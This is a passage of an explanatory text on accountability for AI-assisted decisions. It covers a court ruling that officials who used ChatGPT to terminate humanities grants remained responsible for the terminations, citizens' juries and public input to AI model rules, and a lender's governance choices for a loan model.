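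One version of the notice told grant holders that their projects no longer served the agency's needs and priorities, and that the agency was redirecting money to further the president's agenda. The notice did not mention DEI or ChatGPT. When the case reached court, the government first produced 27 documents as its record of the decision, none of which showed that AI had been used. After the court ordered the government to complete the record and allowed further discovery, it produced about 3,700 more, including the ones about ChatGPT.

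The government argued that it had lawfully carried out the president's orders and reduced spending. According to McMahon, it also suggested that any viewpoint discrimination was ChatGPT's doing. She rejected this, writing that "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. The government could not name one case in which Fox had disagreed with ChatGPT and kept a grant.

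In May 2026, she ruled that the terminations violated the First Amendment and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. The government had to withdraw the notices and inform everyone affected. She did not award damages or order immediate payment, and the ruling came 13 months after the terminations. The plaintiffs had sued Fox and Cavanaugh only in their official roles, so neither man faced a personal penalty in this case.

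The case suggests that people can still be held responsible when they use a language model. The court didn't need to understand ChatGPT's internal computation, because officials had adopted its answers as their own. But the ruling concerns a government, and the First Amendment doesn't bind private lenders. The plaintiffs also had the support of national organisations, and a loan applicant acting alone would find it much harder to obtain 3,700 documents from her lender.

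### What would have prevented the terminations

Better explanations of ChatGPT's answers would probably not have saved the grants. McMahon thought it would not be surprising if ChatGPT had inferred that Fox wanted reasons to end grants and had supplied them. This is speculation, and the words "relate at all" may be enough to explain many of the answers. But even if a researcher had proved her right, the two officials could still have ignored the finding, as they ignored McDonald. An honest notice would have helped the grant holders more. For example, the foundation restoring the Dutch house could have objected immediately if it had learned the actual reason in April 2025.

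An audit of accuracy would easily have found errors, but it would have missed the main legal problem. Each "yes" for a project that staff had marked as not applicable contradicted people who knew the field, and a few experts could have reviewed a sample within days. But McMahon wrote that it did not matter whether the classifications made sense, since the government may not withdraw such grants because it disfavours the ideas behind them. The terminations would have been unconstitutional even if ChatGPT had identified DEI projects perfectly. An auditor who asked who had the authority to end a grant would have come closer to the legal problem.

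The endowment already had a procedure for deliberation. Outside experts review applications, and a council of 26 private citizens advises the chair, who historically accepted its recommendations more than 90% of the time. Putting the DOGE list before this council would have forced someone to define DEI. A member might also have pointed out that Congress had told the endowment to support work on minority cultures. But the law didn't require the council's advice before every action on an existing grant, and the officials who overruled the chair could have overruled the council too.

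So deliberation without enforcement would have failed here. But the court needed a standard to enforce, and much of it came from an earlier deliberation, when Congress set out what the grants were for and who could award them.

### Two juries on accuracy and explanation

No act of Congress settles whether lenders should count five months in a job against an applicant. A citizens' jury is one way to find out what the public thinks. A small group, chosen to reflect the population, hears evidence, discusses it and votes.

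Two such juries, each with 18 members, met in the UK in 2019 to consider whether AI systems should be accurate or explainable. Sabine van der Veer and colleagues published the results in 2021. Over five days, each jury compared three imaginary systems and chose between them for four uses: diagnosing strokes, matching kidneys to transplant patients, screening job applicants and deciding which offenders should enter a rehabilitation programme. The more accurate systems offered less explanation.

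The jurors preferred accuracy to explanation for the two medical uses, but for recruitment and criminal justice they valued explanation at least as much as accuracy. Those who favoured accuracy pointed to the effects of wrong decisions and to more efficient services. Those who favoured explanation said it would help people improve their chances next time and make bias easier to find and correct.

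A loan decision is more like a hiring decision than a decision about a stroke patient, so the results give some support to people who want lenders to explain refusals. The results also fit Cheon's point that patients have more reason than loan applicants to accept an inscrutable system. But the jurors assumed that more accuracy meant less explanation, which Rudin disputes for structured data. They also did not have to consider a system that gives fluent but possibly false reasons. A jury considering the lender's model would need to know about such systems, because the lender is most likely to be offered one.

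The juries influenced the 2020 guidance on explaining AI decisions from the UK's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute. The guidance stresses that a suitable explanation depends on context. It isn't binding, and the juries had no power over any system in use.

### Public input to a model's rules

AI companies have also asked the public about the rules for their models. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 American adults to help write a "constitution", a list of principles that Anthropic uses in training. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. The organisers turned the statements with broad support into principles and trained a small experimental model on them.

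About half of the ideas in the public version overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on the needs of people with disabilities. The model trained on it did about as well in language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's, and showed less bias on a standard test. Anthropic later took a principle on disability rights from this project and added it to the rules for its Claude models.

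In August 2025, OpenAI reported a similar exercise in which more than 1,000 people from several countries judged possible replies to contested requests. The company compared their preferences with its written rules and found broad agreement. Where people disagreed with the rules, it changed some and kept others.

Both exercises affected real products, which the UK juries did not. But they were closer to surveys than to deliberation, because participants mostly gave their opinions separately and did not have to answer one another's arguments. Company staff also decided how to turn the opinions into rules and which rules to adopt. A general rule such as "be impartial" leaves the lender's questions open, because two people can want an impartial model and still disagree about whether it should consider an applicant's job history.

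### Whether such panels change anything

Critics doubt that a few volunteers can speak for everyone, and a jury of 18 is indeed a very weak measure of public opinion. If 12 of 18 jurors prefer a rule, support in the population could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 87%. Supporters reply that a jury is useful mainly for the reasons it gives, which others can examine. A juror who had moved from a temporary to a permanent job could show the lender a flaw in its six-month rule, even if few people are in her position.

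This reply works only if the panel includes enough people whom the lender refused. If the lender refuses 30% of applicants, a random panel of 18 past applicants would include only five or six refused applicants on average. The lender could reserve half the places for them, because they know most about what a refusal does to someone. The panel would then be less representative of all applicants, so the lender should use it to find problems and arguments, not to count votes.

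Cost is a smaller obstacle than it first appears. Paying eighteen people €150 a day for five days would cost the lender €13,500, a little more than it loses on one default in the running case. Facilitators, experts and a venue would probably add several times that amount. Small lenders could share a panel. Lenders could not sensibly convene one after every model update, so they would have to decide in advance which changes are big enough to reopen the discussion.

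The more serious worry is that the lender will ignore the panel, or use it as cover for a decision it has already made. If the lender signs a three-year contract for the model and then asks the panel how to word the refusal letters, the panel can't affect anything important. A supervisor could check for this fairly easily. The lender should consult the panel before it signs, include the option of not using the model, and let someone independent write the briefing. It should also promise to respond publicly to each recommendation within a fixed time, and give reasons for any it rejects.

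Some lenders would break that promise, or give poor reasons. The lender also can't leave every final decision to a panel, because it keeps its legal duties whatever the panel recommends, and no panel can authorise discrimination. But a supervisor can check whether the lender has kept a published commitment. Suppose the lender accepts a recommendation that the refusal rates for good borrowers in the two groups should differ by no more than three percentage points. If the rates are 5% and 13%, it has failed to meet a standard it accepted, and it can't defend itself by switching to a fairness measure that looks better.

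There is still little evidence that deliberation improves decisions about individuals. The juries contributed to guidance, and the companies changed a few rules. Anthropic's experiment found less bias on a test, but it did not measure bias in decisions about real people. To learn more, a lender or supervisor would have to compare branches that adopted a panel's recommendations with branches that did not, and count how many wrong refusals each corrected.

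### What the lender has to settle first

Before the lender uses the model on any application, its managers, loan officers and past applicants would need to discuss at least the following questions. The lender should then name the person who answers for each decision.

| Question | What makes it a choice about values | Who could answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| May the model recommend refusals, or only copy figures from documents? | The first may save more time, but makes refusals harder to explain | Chief executive |
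| Which facts may count against an applicant? | Job history may predict default and still be unfair to people who have just found permanent work | Head of lending |
| Which mistakes matter more? | Refusing fewer good borrowers means accepting more defaults | Head of lending |
| Which groups will the lender compare, and by what measure? | It can't equalise every measure at once | Head of risk |
| How much time will officers have, and when may they overrule the model? | More time per file means higher costs or slower decisions | Operations manager |
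| What will a refused applicant receive, and who will review her case? | A fuller explanation costs more and may help some people exploit the rules | Head of customer service |
| What result would make the lender stop using the model? | Waiting for certainty exposes more applicants to a possible fault | Chief executive |

Some of these choices look technical. Chaturvedi and colleagues give the example of the threshold at which software flags a model's statement as unsupported. A stricter threshold catches more false statements but also sends more correct ones for checking. They want whoever chooses the threshold to record why. The same applies to the lender's cutoff for an acceptable risk of default.

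The record should contain the options the lender considered, the evidence it had, the names or roles of the participants, the objections they raised and the reasons for the final choice. It should also state which version of the system the decision covers and which changes would reopen the decision. Each entry needs a date, so that a supervisor can check whether the lender wrote its reasons before anyone complained.

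Most of this record could be public, although panel members may want their names left out and the lender may have to withhold some security details. The applicant could then look up why the lender counts short employment, find that the panel wanted an exception for people who move to permanent jobs, and ask the head of lending why the lender did not apply it to her.
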